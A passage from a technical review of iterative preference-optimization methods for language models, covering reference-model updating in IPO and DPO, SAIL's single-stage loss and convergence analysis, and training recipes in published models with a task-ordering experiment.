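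*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses many rounds of training mathematically, mainly for IPO, and reaches similar conclusions for DPO. Let α measure how closely the reference follows the policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one replaced every round. If training converges, it produces the same policy as a fixed reference with a penalty of (1 − α)β. At α = 0.9, the effective penalty is a tenth of β. At α = 1, the penalty disappears, and if people's preferences form a consistent order, the policy collapses onto the single best response.

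If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. If λ is the share of responses sampled from the current policy, and the starting reference and all other samples are uniform, the policy oscillates when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

With a fixed reference, fully on-policy sampling and β = 0.1, this happens once each response wins more than about 67% of the time. With β = 0.5, it cannot happen. A stronger penalty, more old data and a more stable reference all help prevent it. Both oscillation and collapse occurred in simulations based on human ratings of real responses, but these simulations did not involve training a language model. They also compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, which makes cycles more likely, so they do not show how common cycles are in practice.

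### SAIL's single loss for a two-level problem

In the two-level problem that Gaur and colleagues study (section 5), the reward model learns from comparisons between its own best policy's responses. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, reduce the problem to one level with the same substitution as DPO. They start from

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]$$

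where π_r is the policy that solves the RL problem for reward r. The substitution leaves an objective for the policy alone:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[F_\theta],\qquad F_\theta=\log\sigma\big(s_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-s_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)$$

This looks like DPO, but θ now also determines which responses the policy samples. The gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[\nabla F_\theta]+\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\,\nabla\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

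The left term is the usual DPO gradient. The right term is a policy gradient with F in place of the reward, so SAIL brings a form of RL back into a single-stage method. This term favours pairs whose winner the policy already predicts well. Ding and colleagues see this as useful exploration because it encourages responses that differ clearly.

It also shifts the optimum. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, two identical samples always have a loss of 0.69, while a mixed pair can have a loss as low as 0.58. SAIL can therefore reduce its average loss by producing more mixed pairs, and its optimal policy gives the better response 58% of the time, compared with 65% for RLHF. Identical samples are rare in real text, but pairs of nearly equal quality have a similar effect.

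In tests with Llama 3 8B, offline DPO won 39.1% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. SAIL won 47.2% when a reward model labelled its new responses and 50.4% when the policy labelled them using its own implied rewards. At most 30% of the data were fresh, and in tests on a smaller model the self-labelled version could become unstable above that share. The main comparison was with offline DPO rather than ordinary online DPO, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the extra gradient and how much from fresh data.

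In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient ascent on SAIL's original objective approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though the policy there may not be the best one. Their guarantee that the objective has a single peak covers only the region near the starting model where β times the distance moved in parameter space is below 0.174. Under their assumptions, every implied reward gap in that region is below 0.35, so the policy predicts no preference more lopsided than 59% to 41%.

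Their solution subtracts γ KL(π_ref‖π_θ) from the objective. (They call this the reverse KL, but it is the forward KL in section 4.) If γ is large enough, the new objective has a single peak over the whole allowed parameter region, and training gets within ε of it using roughly (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples. That peak may differ from the best policy under the original objective.

The proof assumes that only a final linear layer changes, that its parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, and that every change to them noticeably affects the output. It also assumes a smooth objective and gradient estimates that are correct on average. As stated, the error bound shrinks only if the objective's greatest curvature is less than about 1.6 times its smallest, although standard results for such objectives are less restrictive. The algorithm as written also fails the assumption about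 gradients, because it differentiates the loss on sampled pairs, which leaves out SAIL's policy-gradient term.

In experiments that trained more than the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 22% for DPO, 23% for SAIL and 34% with the added penalty. Most of the improvement therefore came from limiting drift rather than from SAIL's own loss.

### Methods in published models

Developers of released models often combine these methods. Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, went through SFT, then DPO, then RL on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with GRPO on both checkable and open-ended tasks.

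*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) trains a model to describe videos with sound, using several rounds of DPO and periodically updating the reference model. According to the paper, the gap between policy and reference grows during training until the reference model's samples no longer guide the policy. The paper also reports that DPO can be unstable without supervised training alongside it and tends to get stuck after several rounds. To counter this, the method changes the loss and trains only a small set of added weights, which it merges into the model and replaces with a new set between rounds. Its use of DPO is therefore not evidence that repeated DPO is stable by default.

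The order of tasks can matter as much as the algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train one model on chat and then mathematics, another on mathematics and then chat, and a third on both at once.

| Training tasks | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
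| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on chat last erased the improvement in mathematics and left the model below its original score of 47.4%. Training on mathematics last kept most of that improvement and gave the highest chat score. This supports training on checkable problems last, as Tülu 3 did, but the effect of the order may come from the tasks and their rewards, since the algorithm was the same in every run.
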